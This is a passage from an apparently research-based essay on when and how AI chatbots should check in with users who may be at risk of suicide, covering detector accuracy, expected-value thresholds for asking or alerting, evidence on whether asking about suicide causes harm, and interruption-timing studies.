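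Stamatis and colleagues had the advantage of 20,000 real conversations from Ash users who had agreed to share data for research. They had an AI judge read each conversation four times. Of the 10,000 conversations from September 2025, clinicians reviewed the 276 that the judge had flagged at least once but the live classifier had missed. They found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in only 45. The false alarms took more time than the clinicians had, so the team required three flags out of four for the 10,000 conversations from December. That left 68 to review, and 35 of them involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm.

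The live classifier missed 80 confirmed cases in total, but Ash offered crisis resources in 77 of them. This is a good reason to have both the chatbot and a separate classifier look for risk.

Clinicians also read 600 randomly chosen conversations without seeing the judge's results. Six of them, or 1.0%, involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Using the stricter December rule, the judge flagged all six and five others, for a positive predictive value of 55%. With only 11 flags, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 23% to 83%. The high base rate also raised this value, since people come to Ash to talk about their mental health. If the same judge were just as accurate on conversations with a base rate of 0.15%, its positive predictive value would be about 15%.

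Comparable figures for the large general chatbots are missing. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) found no complete public data on how many US conversations each year involve someone seeking support over suicide or self-harm, or on how many of those conversations involve a chatbot making things worse or failing to discourage self-harm or suicide.

### Detecting distress and predicting an attempt

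These tests measured whether a detector could recognize signs of risk in what someone had typed. None tracked what happened to users afterward. A person can write about wanting to die and never attempt suicide, or attempt it without having told a chatbot anything. The 12% in the worked example is therefore the share of flagged people who have expressed suicidal planning or intent. The share who will attempt suicide is probably much smaller.

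Researchers have tried for decades to predict suicide and self-harm, mostly from medical records. *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (Belsher et al., 2019) reviewed 64 models, drawing on studies with more than 14 million participants. Most of the models had good overall accuracy. But in most cases, their predictions that someone would die by suicide were right 1% of the time or less. Suicide deaths are so rare that a model can classify nearly everyone correctly and still be wrong about almost everyone it flags.

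Newer methods have not changed this much. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) combined results from 53 studies. In those that followed groups of patients over time, the algorithms correctly classified about 95% of the people who did not later die by suicide or need hospital treatment for self-harm, but fewer than half of those who did. The positive predictive value was 6% for suicide and 17% for self-harm, often in patients already at raised risk. In the general population, where about one person in 10,000 dies by suicide each year, an algorithm of similar quality would be right about 0.1% of the times it flagged someone.

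Spittal and colleagues conclude that the algorithms are too inaccurate to screen people or to decide who gets treatment. They recommend that hospitals assess the needs of every patient who comes in after self-harm and offer all of them follow-up care. A chatbot company can't copy this directly, because it has no group of users already known to have harmed themselves. It could still make some help easy for everyone to find, whatever risk the detector estimates.

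Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, are more hopeful. They reviewed 167 models and found that researchers had tested only 14 of them on new groups of people. In those tests, when comparing a person who later self-harmed or died by suicide with one who did not, the typical model gave the first person the higher risk score about 81% of the time. Models that doctors use for heart disease perform similarly, and the reviewers say that pessimism about predicting suicide "is not evidence-based". They identify five models that performed well, although they rate nearly all of the research at high risk of bias.

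The two reviews from 2025 disagree partly because they emphasize different measures. How well a model ranks pairs of people does not depend on the base rate, but its positive predictive value does, so a model can rank people well and still have a low positive predictive value. For a chatbot that may interrupt someone, positive predictive value matters more. Three of the five better models predict suicide death, and two of those three overestimated the risk by a factor of two to four for patients in the top 0.5%, the people an alert would be most likely to select.

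A chatbot may also have information that medical records lack, such as a plan someone describes minutes after forming it. This could make short-term prediction easier, but the reviews can't show whether it does. For now, a flag is much better evidence that a person has said something worrying than that they are about to act on it. That person may still want to be asked about what they said, even if they would never have made an attempt.

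## Deciding whether to stay silent, ask or act

A flag that is right only 12% of the time can still be worth responding to if the response helps a lot when the flag is right and does little harm when it is wrong. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz turned this comparison into a rule, which he developed, after Lumière, for a Microsoft program called LookOut. LookOut read the emails a user opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. It could then do nothing, ask whether the user wanted help, or open the calendar and fill in the details.

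### The expected-value rule

Leave asking aside for now. The user either wants the service or does not, and the program either acts or stays silent, which makes four possible outcomes. The designer gives each outcome a value. The expected value of acting is the average of its two outcomes, weighted by how likely they are. If *p* is the probability that the user wants the service:

expected value of acting = *p* × (value of wanted help) + (1 − *p*) × (value of unwanted help)

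expected value of silence = *p* × (value of missing someone who wanted help) + (1 − *p*) × (value of rightly staying silent)

The threshold probability is the point where the two are equal, and above it acting is better. Finding it takes only two quantities. The benefit of a correct action, *B*, is how much better acting is than silence when the user wants help. The cost of a false alarm, *C*, is how much worse acting is than silence when the user does not. The expected values are equal when *p* × *B* = (1 − *p*) × *C*, so:

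threshold probability = *C* / (*C* + *B*)

If a false alarm does as much harm as a correct action does good, the threshold is 50%. If the good is nine times the harm, the threshold is 10%. Horvitz notes that an unwanted interruption does more harm when the user is focused on another task, which raises the threshold, and that failing to help does more harm when the user is rushed, which lowers it.

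Asking tends to have the highest expected value when the probability that the user wants the software to act is neither low nor high. An unneeded question is less of a nuisance than an unneeded appointment, but when the user does want the appointment, answering a question first is slower than just getting it. This gives one threshold between silence and asking and a higher one between asking and acting. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) had already derived a similar rule for doctors, with one probability of disease below which they should withhold treatment, another above which they should treat without further tests, and testing best in between. Unlike a blood test, though, a question about suicide depends on the person's willingness to tell the truth.

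Horvitz's twelve principles include weighing benefits against drawbacks and asking when unsure. Others are also relevant to check-ins. A wrong guess should burden the user as little as possible, so an offer should be easy to refuse and should go away if ignored. When uncertain, a program should do less but do it correctly. For example, if LookOut couldn't determine the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the right week. Horvitz also wanted programs to consider the user's attention, behave politely, remember recent interactions and let the user start or stop the service directly.

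His last principle, that a program should keep learning from its user, is harder to apply in a crisis. Even when LookOut stayed silent, it could observe whether someone opened the calendar after reading a message. A chatbot that stays silent usually doesn't find out whether the user was in danger. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that help without being asked, calls this selective feedback. A system trained on the reactions it can observe will favor moments when people readily accept help, and may overlook other people who would have benefited.

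### A worked example

The values below are illustrative. They compare each response with silence, so silence scores 0 in both columns. Silence can still harm someone at risk, and the values for the other responses already account for that harm.

| Response | User is at risk | User is not at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 0 | 0 |
| Ask the user | +20 | −1 |
| Alert another person | +30 | −40 |

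A needless question causes a moment of awkwardness. A needless alert can expose private messages to a relative and frighten both people.

Asking is better than silence when the probability of risk is above 1 / (1 + 20), or 4.8%. Alerting is better than asking only above 39 / (39 + 10), or 79.6%, because compared with asking, an alert gains 10 if the user is at risk and loses 39 if not. Alerting is better than silence above 57%, but asking is better than both until the probability reaches 79.6%.

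Suppose the user has already chosen a contact and agreed to alerts, and that this halves the penalty for a false alert, from 40 to 20. Alerting is then better than asking when the probability that the user is in crisis is above 19 / (19 + 10), or 65.5%. The table below applies these values to flags of different quality, including the 12% and 71% from the earlier false-alarm example.

| Chance that the flag is right | Ask | Alert | Alert with prior consent | Best response |
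|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.8 | −39.3 | −19.5 | Stay silent |
| 12% | +1.5 | −31.6 | −14.0 | Ask |
| 71% | +13.9 | +9.7 | +15.5 | Ask, or alert with prior consent |
| 90% | +17.9 | +23.0 | +25.0 | Alert |

At 12%, asking is slightly better than silence, and an alert would do far more harm than good even with consent. At 71%, consent changes the best response from asking to alerting, although the detector is no more accurate. The rule does not support asking every user every week. At OpenAI's estimated base rate of 0.15%, asking would score about −1 per person because nearly everyone would get a needless question.

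A chatbot has other options too. Tang and colleagues distinguish asking from assisting, which means giving information or a suggestion that the user can reject. Showing a helpline card is a form of assisting. Suppose a card is worth +8 to someone at risk and −0.2 to someone who doesn't need it. It is then the best response when the probability that the user is at risk is between about 2.4% and 6.3%. If an unneeded card is worth −0.5 instead, the card is never the best response, because asking is better than the card whenever the card is better than silence. A card for weak flags therefore makes sense only if it bothers people much less than a question does.

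A user's answer to a question also changes the estimated probability that they are at risk. Suppose that 70% of people at risk say yes when a chatbot asks about suicidal thoughts, and that 2% of other people do. If the estimate was 12% before the question, a yes raises it to about 83%, which is enough to justify an alert even without prior consent. A no lowers it to about 4%, and the chatbot should drop the subject.

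If only 40% of people at risk answer truthfully, however, a "no" still leaves the probability that someone is at risk at nearly 8%. A chatbot that applied the rule mechanically would immediately ask again, and again after the next "no". The values used in the rule therefore have to change after each question, because a repeated question annoys people more and reveals less. Tang and colleagues point out that a question has no value as information if no possible answer would change the system's beliefs, the actions it may take or what it would do next. Asking can still help in itself, for example when someone is relieved that the subject has finally come up.

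Some evidence suggests that direct questions add information. *Assessing the Need for Mental Health Support From Free-Text Responses* tested language models that estimated people's need for support from their written answers to prompts. The estimates improved when one of the prompts asked explicitly about suicidality. Part of the improvement probably came from the study's design, because the therapists who supplied the comparison ratings had just assessed self-harm and suicidality themselves.

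### Does asking about suicide cause harm?

The case for asking at 12% depends on scoring a needless question at −1. If that score were below about −2.7, silence would be better. The worst possibility is that the question itself makes someone suicidal, which many doctors have feared. *Does asking about suicide and related behaviours induce suicidal ideation?* (Dazzi, Gribble and colleagues, 2014) cites a survey of 103 English general practitioners, a third of whom believed that such questions could induce thoughts of self-harm.

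Dazzi and colleagues reviewed 13 papers published between 2001 and 2013, and none reported a statistically significant rise in suicidal thoughts among people who were asked about them. In one study, researchers asked 1,172 high-school students about suicide and gave another 1,170 a survey with no sensitive questions. The students who answered the suicide questions had lower distress scores afterward. The reviewers suggest that talking about suicide may reduce suicidal thoughts, but several of the papers tested phone counseling, follow-up calls or a school prevention program, so the benefit may have come from that help rather than from the questions.

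A later review, *On the Iatrogenic Risk of Assessing Suicidality* (2017), pooled 13 articles and found no statistically significant harm from the assessment itself. *The benefits and risks of asking research participants about suicide* (2018) pooled 18 studies and found a small reduction in suicidal thoughts and about 29% lower odds of suicidal behavior among people exposed to questions or other material about suicide. According to The Mental Elf's *Asking about suicide does not cause harm, in fact it may help*, the reduction in suicidal thoughts came from studies that compared the same people before and after exposure. Studies with a separate comparison group found no effect on suicidal thoughts, so some of the apparent benefit may be improvement that would have happened anyway.

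A newer meta-analysis by Polihronis, Cloutier and colleagues used only studies that compared people who were asked with people who were not. It found no significant effect on suicidal thoughts or behavior, self-injury or distress across eight of these studies. The reviewers still want more high-quality trials before firmly ruling out harm. Small increases are hard to detect. Shaughnessy, a professor of family medicine, describes a trial in which 28.0% of patients in one group and 24.1% in the other later said they had felt life was not worth living. The difference was not significant, but the researchers had designed the trial to detect a 50% increase in suicidal thoughts, so it could easily have missed a smaller one.

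Averages can also hide people who react badly. Dazzi and colleagues describe a study of 63 women with borderline personality disorder who had attempted suicide before. Their suicidal feelings rose during 16.4% of the assessment sessions and fell during 17.5%. In separate interviews with 63 people who had a history of self-harm or suicidality, 22% felt worse by the end, mostly because the conversation had reminded them of their difficulties or made them ashamed. *Suicidal ideation and research ethics committees*, a published reply to the review, correctly objects that nobody can rule out harm to a particular participant, though staying silent may also cause harm.

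In nearly all of this research, clinicians or researchers chose the questions and arranged the setting. The participants in the studies that Blades and colleagues pooled had research ethics protections, and probably safeguards such as someone to contact. A ChatGPT user who wanted help with a cover letter hasn't agreed to be asked such questions. Many of the studies also asked everyone in a group, so the question implied nothing about any one person, whereas a chatbot's check-in singles someone out. In the pooled results, interviews slightly reduced distress and surveys had no effect, but it isn't clear which a chatbot's question resembles more.

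Automated questions are closer to a chatbot check-in, and the research on them is a little less reassuring. For *Qualitative content analysis of reactivity effects and feasibility of ecological momentary assessments*, Spangenberg, Spahn and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had left psychiatric hospitals after a suicide attempt or crisis. A phone app had asked them about suicidal thoughts several times a day for about three weeks, then on two days a week for six months. Some said the questions had intensified their suicidal thoughts, or brought them on when they were thinking about something else. These effects lasted a few hours at most, and nobody said the questions had led to a suicidal act. Others found the app steadying and felt less alone. The participants had volunteered and knew that nobody was monitoring their answers.

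What happens after the question may matter as much as asking it. *Potential Harms of Feedback After Web-Based Depression Screening* found no general worsening among people who received automated feedback on an online depression test, but couldn't rule out a link between untailored feedback and more suicidal thoughts. Human follow-up went better in *Development and preliminary evaluation of a suicidal risk assessment protocol*. In that medical trial, a questionnaire flagged 41 of 780 participants, and trained researchers phoned them. One declined the assessment. None of the other 40 was found to be at high risk, but all but two wanted information about support services. The calls were probably more welcome because they came from a trial the participants had joined.

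Together, these studies make it unlikely that a single direct question often makes someone suicidal. They are much weaker evidence about the other harms the −1 must cover, which are annoyance, embarrassment and lost trust in the chatbot. The harm will also vary from person to person. Most of the women interviewed for *Women’s awareness of perinatal mental health conditions*, a study in two regions of India, did not object to questions about suicidal thoughts, but a minority found them unacceptable or feared they would cause distress at a sensitive time.

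### Being in danger and wanting help

Horvitz's *p* is the probability that the user wants the service, whereas a risk detector estimates the probability that the user is in danger. A user in crisis can be in danger without wanting help. *The impact of attitudes as a mediator* found that people who were currently injuring themselves were less likely to say they would seek help for mental health problems than people who had stopped or had never done so. One participant in Spangenberg and colleagues' study had told nobody about wanting to die because their spouse would have tried to stop them.

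This pattern doesn't always hold. *Suicide Risk Help-Seeking Among Middle- to Old-Age Adults* reviewed research in which people with current or past suicidal thoughts were more likely to seek help. A designer therefore can't use a fixed formula to estimate willingness from danger. Relying on danger alone assumes that every user at risk would benefit equally from a question, while relying on willingness alone would leave the chatbot silent with some of the people most determined to die.

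One recent system estimates both. In *PRISM* (2026), Fu, Tan and colleagues set a minimum probability that the user will accept help, and lower it as the estimated need rises:

required chance of acceptance = *C* / (*C* + need × cost of a missed case)

With a false-alarm cost of 1 and a missed-case cost of 20, a user with a 12% chance of needing help would get an offer only if the chance of acceptance was at least 29%. If the chance of needing help was 71%, the required chance of acceptance would fall to about 7%. This is sensible for the coding, writing and daily-life tasks on which Fu and colleagues tested the system. AI judges counted about 23% of its offers as false alarms, compared with 50% for an earlier agent. The formula has a serious flaw in a crisis, because a likely refusal can stop the chatbot from offering help, though a user who refuses a helpline may still remember later that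 the chatbot offered one.

More complex rules also need more accurate probabilities. When Fu and colleagues tested the thresholds without the rest of their system, a fixed threshold of 50% caught 92% of the cases in which help was welcome, while a threshold that varied with the estimated need for help caught only 72%. They attribute this to poorly calibrated estimates of need. Estimates are well calibrated if, for example, about 12% of the flags given a 12% probability are correct. A crisis detector can easily be poorly calibrated. Horvitz trained LookOut on about 1,000 messages, half of which concerned scheduling. A crisis detector trained on a similarly even split would produce probabilities far too high for ordinary conversations, where danger is rare, unless the developer corrected for the difference.

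"At risk" also covers very different situations. Dr. Whiteside, a clinician interviewed in Psychiatric Times (2025), says a chatbot should first work out whether someone plans to act today or has thoughts that come and go, and should push harder for human contact as distress rises. The +20 and +30 in the example are averages across both groups. A designer who could tell the two groups apart would need a separate row of values for each.

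### Who chooses the values

LookOut came with default values, but users could change them or set the two thresholds directly. A chatbot company could offer similar settings to people while they are not in crisis, but few people change their settings, so the company's defaults would apply in most cases. Ryan McBain, a researcher interviewed in Harvard Gazette's *How close are we to having chatbots officially offer counseling* (2025), cares most about having an agreed process for deciding what is tolerable, in which experts set the limits and professional bodies or legislators endorse them. He also thinks that chatbots should not penalize people for sharing an emotional state, which in effect means giving more weight to avoiding false alarms.

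Mistakes affect a company differently from its users. Speaking of Suicide's *Chatbots and Suicide* (2025) cites news coverage of lawsuits that blame ChatGPT for suicides. A missed crisis can lead to a lawsuit, whereas a pointless question will probably just irritate the user. If fear of lawsuits led a company to value a correct alert at +60 instead of +30, its threshold for alerting without prior consent would fall from 79.6% to 49.4%, and the 71% flags would trigger alerts. Fear of privacy claims could instead raise the threshold from 79.6% to 88.8%, if the company doubled the penalty it assigns to a false alert to 80. The lawsuits show that companies face legal pressure, but they don't show that any company has changed its thresholds in response.

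Perhaps some limits should hold no matter how large the benefit of crossing them. Tang and colleagues argue that a lack of permission can't be treated as just another drawback, because a large enough benefit would always outweigh it. They would remove any action the user has not authorized from the options before comparing their values, while still letting the system ask for permission. In the worked example, this would rule out an alert without consent even at 95%. That protects users from a company that inflates the benefits, but it could also prevent an alert about someone who is about to die and never opened the settings page. The law can also rule out silence. California and New York require a referral when a user of a companion chatbot expresses suicidal thoughts, so the rule can only help decide what to do beyond that.

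Companies may prefer to pick a threshold by judgment, without writing down how they value each outcome. As Horvitz observes, a threshold chosen directly still implies such values, and a reviewer can work them out. A company whose chatbot asks about suicide whenever the probability exceeds 1% is treating the benefit of a correct question as at least 99 times the harm of a needless one. If the chatbot waits until 20%, the ratio is only 4 to 1, and the company should be able to explain why it considers a needless question so harmful.

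## Choosing when and how visibly to interrupt

The worked example scored a needless question at −1, but the same question can bother a user more or less depending on when it appears and how hard it is to ignore. Researchers have measured both effects, though almost entirely on people doing office work, puzzles or programming. None of the experiments below recruited people in crisis.

### Why interruptions cost less at a breakpoint

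An interruption is usually least disruptive at a breakpoint, a pause between tasks or parts of a task. *Opportune moments for task interruptions* (2025) gives two explanations. The first is workload. People hold parts of a task in mind while they work on it and stop when they finish, so an interruption at a breakpoint displaces less. The second is memory. Someone who returns to a half-finished task has to recall what they were doing and how far they had got, and those memories start to fade within seconds.

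The experiment in that paper gives stronger support for the effect than for either explanation of it. Forty-eight psychology students sorted digits in a fixed sequence of six quick steps, which they were likely to remember as two groups of three. Interruptions before the third step slowed them more than interruptions before the fourth, where a new group began. But when the researchers arranged the steps so that the third should demand more effort, interruptions before it did not cause the extra slowing they had predicted.

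*On the need for attention-aware systems* (Bailey and Konstan, 2006) provides the clearest evidence on how interruptions feel. In the experiment, 50 people did tasks lasting about 30 seconds, such as adding four numbers or answering questions about a passage. From time to time, a window covered their work and gave them a second task, either picking a headline for a news item or deciding what to do with some shares. Half the participants saw this window about halfway through a task, and the other half saw it between tasks, so both groups did the same amount of work.

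People in the first group found the interruptions 31% to 106% more annoying, depending on the main task. On a scale from 20 to 80, their anxiety rose by 11.7 points over the session, compared with 6.3 in the other group. They also took 3% to 27% longer on tasks with an interruption than on similar tasks without one.

The first group also made twice as many errors. Its members made about as many on uninterrupted tasks as on interrupted ones, so what happened during the interrupted tasks doesn't explain the difference. Bailey and Konstan suggest that they were reserving some attention for the next window. If so, users who have learned to expect pop-ups may make more errors even when none appears.

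Even at a breakpoint, an interruption could annoy people, especially after a hard task. People who had just finished the hardest task, adding numbers, rated their annoyance at 10.3 on a 25-point scale, compared with 4.8 for people who had just filled in a simple form. One participant said that the harder the task had been, the more they wanted a break before starting something else. Waiting a few seconds after a demanding task before interrupting might therefore help.

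In *If Not Now, When?*, Adamczyk and Bailey (2004) tried to predict good moments to interrupt people doing more realistic work. They asked 25 people to watch recordings of computer tasks and mark where one step ended and the next began. The predicted best moments were the breaks between steps that most viewers had marked, and the worst were in the middle of steps on which viewers disagreed. They then used a full-screen news quiz to interrupt 16 other people who were editing a document, summarizing a video or searching the web.

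Annoyance was 56% higher at the worst moments than at the best. Participants also rated the software as 43% more respectful of their work when it interrupted at the best moments, although the timing made no measurable difference to how long they took. Part of this is unsurprising, because the worst moment in the video task was during the video, when the quiz blocked the picture. Annoyance was 43% higher at random moments than at the best ones, but the paper does not report that difference as statistically significant. The study is better evidence for avoiding bad moments than for being able to find ideal ones.

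When Horvitz was developing LookOut, the email scheduling program, he recorded how long several users spent on a message before opening the scheduling tool themselves. This time increased with the length of the message, slowly at first, then steeply, before leveling off. LookOut used this pattern to give users time to read before it offered help. A chatbot could similarly give a user time to read a long reply before showing a helpline card beside it. Horvitz also warned that a delay can reduce the value of help, which is a much more serious concern for a helpline than for calendar scheduling.

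### Breakpoints in a conversation

Adamczyk and Bailey cite Daniel McFarlane's widely used list of four ways to coordinate an interruption. An immediate interruption appears as soon as the software has something to show, such as a chatbot screen that appears the moment a classifier flags a message. In a negotiated interruption, the software signals that something is waiting and the person decides when to look, as with a folded helpline card that the user can open. A mediated interruption goes through an intermediary, often another program, that estimates when the person is free. For example, a chatbot might hold back a question until the user has finished a task. A scheduled interruption, such as a break reminder, comes at a set time.

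Typed conversation has frequent breakpoints, because users who press send have usually finished a thought and expect a reply. A check-in within the next reply arrives at one of these breakpoints, whereas a card that appears while they are typing interrupts them. Some people split one thought across several messages, though, so pressing send doesn't always mean they have finished.

The subject of the interruption matters too. The news items and share prices in these experiments were unrelated to the participants' work, so people had to switch tasks to deal with them. Someone who has just written that they can't go on can answer a question about suicide without such a switch, because the question continues the topic. It would be stranger for the chatbot to talk about something else while waiting for a better moment.

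A check-in interrupts another task when the sign of risk is incidental, as when a user asking for help with a spreadsheet mentions feeling hopeless. Waiting until the spreadsheet is finished would make an unnecessary check-in less annoying, but the user may close the app before then.

The values from the worked example show how to weigh these. At a 12% chance of risk, asking immediately scored about +1.5. Suppose that waiting for a breakpoint cuts the penalty for a needless question from 1 to 0.64, which is roughly how much lower average annoyance was in Bailey and Konstan's second group. Asking at the breakpoint then scores about +1.8 if the user is still there, so waiting is worthwhile if fewer than about 17% of such users leave first. At a 71% chance of risk, waiting is worthwhile only if fewer than 1% leave, because better timing adds almost nothing to the score and a user leaving before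 the question lowers it a great deal.

This calculation works only if a question asked later helps as much as one asked now, which is not true in acute danger. If someone describes a plan to act tonight, a chatbot should address it in its next message, whatever else the conversation is about. In less urgent cases, a company could check its records to see how often users leave within a few minutes of a weak flag, and set the delay accordingly.

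### How noticeable the check-in should be

Designers can also adjust how quickly and strongly a check-in attracts attention, which is called its attentional draw. In *Matching Attentional Draw with Utility in Interruption*, Gluck, Bunt and McGrenere (2007) tested an older guideline that software should use conspicuous signals for important messages and subtle ones for the rest.

In their first experiment, they looked for signals that people noticed at clearly different speeds. Twelve people played a card-matching game and edited a table of numbers while a small blue circle in the corner of the screen occasionally changed in one of ten ways. They pressed the space bar when they noticed a change. On average, they took about nine seconds to notice a yellow exclamation mark inside the circle, just over three seconds to notice a slow pulse in the circle's size, and about one second to notice a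 copy of the circle following the mouse pointer. Most ranked this last signal among the most annoying.

In the second experiment, 24 other people played the card game and received 15 hints over 17 minutes. The best hints showed where five matching pairs were. The middling ones pointed to a possible pair and were right 40% of the time. The rest were useless remarks, such as one about the nice weather. In one round, the best hints came with the circle that followed the pointer, the middling ones with the pulse, and the useless ones with the exclamation mark. In another round, every hint came with the pulse. A third round had no hints.

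Gluck and colleagues analyzed 20 participants, excluding four who had missed too many hints. Participants found the hints less annoying and more beneficial when the signal matched how useful the hint was, and 15 of the 20 preferred that round to the other two. The hints were equally good in both rounds, and neither scores nor mental workload differed significantly. The signal that followed the pointer had been the most disliked when it meant nothing, but once it led to the best hints, 35% of the players said, without being asked, that they liked or loved it.

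This is a good reason to keep the most forceful check-ins for the most serious situations. But the researchers had written the hints themselves and knew exactly how useful each one was. They warn designers not to rely on the method when ratings of usefulness are unreliable, as a crisis detector's usually are. If a chatbot used its loudest signal for flags that are right 12% of the time, about seven of every eight loud signals would be false alarms.

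They also recommend telling users what the signals mean, because some players never worked it out and others did not trust the pattern they noticed. But in a crisis, a user who knows that a full screen means "high risk" can see how the software has rated them, and might choose milder words next time to avoid it. Also, 40% of the players learned to ignore the hints with the subtlest signal, which was sensible in a card game but would be dangerous with a helpline card.

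A chatbot's usual options can't be ranked simply by how much attention they draw. A sentence in the reply blocks nothing and is hard to miss because the user is already looking there, although it can be easy to overlook in a long answer. It also suits a question, because the user can type a response. A card beside the reply keeps a phone number in view without changing what the chatbot writes, but someone absorbed in the conversation may notice it late or not at all. A screen that the user must dismiss will get at least a glance, but it also stops the user from typing, possibly in the middle of a disclosure.

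In both Bailey and Konstan's experiment and Adamczyk and Bailey's, the interruptions covered participants' work until the participants dealt with them. The annoyance figures therefore apply much better to a screen that users must dismiss than to a sentence in a chatbot's reply, and they are not an estimate of how annoying a question in conversation would be.

Suppose that putting the question on such a screen raises the harm of asking needlessly from 1 to 3. If the benefit of a correct question stays at 20, the threshold probability for asking rises from 4.8% to 3 / (3 + 20), or 13%. The 12% flag would then justify asking in the reply but not on the screen. If the screen led more people at risk to see the question, and this raised the benefit to 24, the threshold would fall to about 11%, and the same flag would justify using the screen. The choice therefore depends on how many people overlook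 the question when it is only in the reply, which a company can measure.

Gluck and colleagues also suggest that when software has something to offer at a bad moment, it can use a subtle signal instead of postponing the offer. The user with the spreadsheet would get a small card immediately, so they would have a chance to see it even if they closed the app before the chatbot found a good time to ask.

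### Timing in newer AI assistants

Recent assistants can interpret what a person is doing far better than Office could in 1997, but studies of them suggest that timing is still hard. In *Assistance or Disruption?*, Pu, Lazaro and colleagues (2025) built a programming assistant that offered help when, for example, a programmer finished a block of code, ran the program or stopped typing. Eighteen people used versions of it on small projects. The assistant acted unprompted 398 times. People engaged with it in 53% of these cases and ignored or overlooked it in 35%. The other 12% were disruptions, in which people turned to the assistant and found it unhelpful.

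Interrupting at breakpoints worked best overall. People engaged with 67% of the offers made after they ran a program, when they had new results and were ready for comments. They ignored about half of the offers made after they finished a block of code, often because the assistant only acknowledged the work and asked if they needed anything else, so a well-timed interruption still has to contain something useful. Even with this timing, people rated the version with no visible sign of what the assistant was doing at 4.6 out of 7 for disruption, compared with 1.6 for a version that mostly waited for them to ask.

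Inactivity was a poor cue for interrupting, because participants who stopped typing for a long time were often thinking hard and preferred to work on the problem before asking for help. The Lumière prototype had already allowed for this possibility in the 1990s. In a conversation about suicide, a long silence after a question may mean that the person is looking for words, and a second prompt from the chatbot could cut them off.

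Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Chime In?*, studied the timing of help separately from its quality. They had 89 people chat in small groups about research topics or plans for a trip or event. Afterward the participants wrote factual messages that an AI system could have added, and marked the best place for each one and the range of acceptable places. The researchers then gave these messages to 15 models, which followed each conversation turn by turn and decided when to speak.

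The models chose a turn that at least one participant considered ideal 19.0% of the time. People from outside the group did only a little better under the same conditions, at 23.7%. The models spoke earlier than any participant considered acceptable in 46.4% of cases, and later than any considered acceptable in only 1.0%. Wang and colleagues found that 93% of the models' written justifications for speaking were based only on the message's relevance, and almost none addressed whether a later moment might be better.

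When someone may be in danger, speaking too early is better than speaking too late, so this bias is less worrying in a crisis than in a discussion of hotel prices. It could still do harm. A model that speaks whenever it has something relevant to say may ask about suicide at the first dark remark, before the person has explained what happened. If it waits one or two messages to ask, the person might see that it took their explanation into account.

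The task was much easier when the models could read the whole conversation before choosing. They found an ideal turn 57.8% of the time, and 92.7% of their choices fell within at least one person's acceptable range. Anyone who reviews a finished transcript after something has gone wrong has the same advantage, and may overestimate how obvious the right moment was.

A third study, *Sensing What Surveys Miss* (Liu, Karoui and colleagues, 2026), tried to detect when people needed help by measuring their physical responses as well as their behavior. Thirty-two people answered general-knowledge questions while finger sensors measured changes in sweating and software tracked their mouse movements. When the combined signal suggested that someone was overloaded, the system offered an explanation of the question. It adjusted its threshold for offering help during the session. The researchers compared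 this system with one version that adjusted the threshold in the opposite direction and another that adjusted it at random.

People accepted 68% of the offers from the properly adjusted version, 44% from the random one and 39% from the reversed one. With the properly adjusted version, they also answered more questions correctly (62%, compared with 55% and 51%) and believed more strongly that the system was acting in their interest. The acceptance figures make the system look somewhat better than it is, because it used people's reactions to earlier offers to decide when to make the next one.

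The detector behind the well-timed offers was right about whether people wanted help only 61% of the time. This was good enough because the questions were hard and many people needed help; in the earlier test block, participants had answered 41% correctly. If a crisis detector were right 61% of the time both for people at risk and for everyone else, only about 0.2% of its flags would be correct at OpenAI's estimated base rate. Careful timing can make people more willing to accept help, but it can't make up for a detector that flags the wrong people.

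### Reminders that run on a timer

Break reminders avoid the detection problem because they don't depend on what the user has written. OpenAI began showing them during long ChatGPT sessions in August 2025, according to *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025). The announcement's example is headed "Just checking in" and includes the question "is this a good time for a break?", but it isn't a check-in in the sense used here. The user can press "Keep chatting" or "This was helpful", and neither label indicates that the button will end the conversation.

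OpenAI did not say how long a session must last before the reminder appears, or report whether people took breaks after seeing it. It said only that it would keep adjusting the reminder's timing and form. By that autumn, OpenAI was listing the reminders alongside crisis hotlines and safety routing when it described its work to support people in distress. No evidence cited here shows that the reminders help such people. Session length is also an unreliable sign of distress, because someone can be in danger five minutes into a conversation or spend four hours happily editing a novel.

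Of the experiments above, Adamczyk and Bailey's random condition is the closest to a timer. Random timing is tolerable when it can only briefly irritate someone working on a spreadsheet, but a chatbot's timed break reminder can appear just after a user has admitted to thinking about suicide. Many people in Varadarajan and colleagues' survey had turned to AI to avoid being a burden, and someone with that worry might take a suggested break as a hint that they had become one. Nobody appears to have tested this. A chatbot that already checks messages for risk could easily avoid the problem by holding back optional break reminders while the conversation is about self-harm.

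Reminders that a chatbot is not human face a more serious objection. In a February 2026 opinion paper, Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argued that such reminders may fail to protect users and could hurt some of them. According to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots could be harmful, researchers say*, they point out that people in relationships with chatbots generally know they are not talking to a person and become attached anyway. Many confide in a chatbot because it is not a person who might judge them or repeat what they say, and confiding tends to strengthen attachment. A reminder might therefore encourage the closeness that legislators hoped it would prevent.

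The two researchers also argue that the reminder can cause distress. Some people get real support from a chatbot and are sad that it is not human. Laestadius thinks that telling an isolated person their only source of support isn't human may leave them feeling more alone. The researchers' most serious warning is that a reminder could contribute to suicidal thoughts in someone who wants to join the chatbot in its own world. As evidence, Campos-Castillo cites the final message of one young person who died by suicide, but the message can't show that a reminder played any part.

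This argument draws on related research, not on an experiment with reminders. It is most convincing for adults who knowingly sought out a chatbot for company. A user who has come to believe that the chatbot is conscious or divine may need to hear that it is not, and OpenAI has acknowledged that its GPT-4o model sometimes failed to recognize signs of delusion. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo accept that reminders can be useful in some contexts, and they expect less harm when the conversation is less emotional. They want research on when chatbots should send reminders and when they should pause them. According to Michigan State University (2026), where Campos-Castillo works, they also want to know how reminders affect emotional dependence and which phrasing works best.

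Operators covered by New York's law can't wait for that research, because the law requires a notice at least every three hours, with no exception for users in distress. But they can apparently show a notice early. A chatbot could look for a breakpoint during the third hour, such as the end of a topic or the user's return from a pause, and give the notice then. The deadline would then be less likely to fall in the middle of a conversation about suicide.

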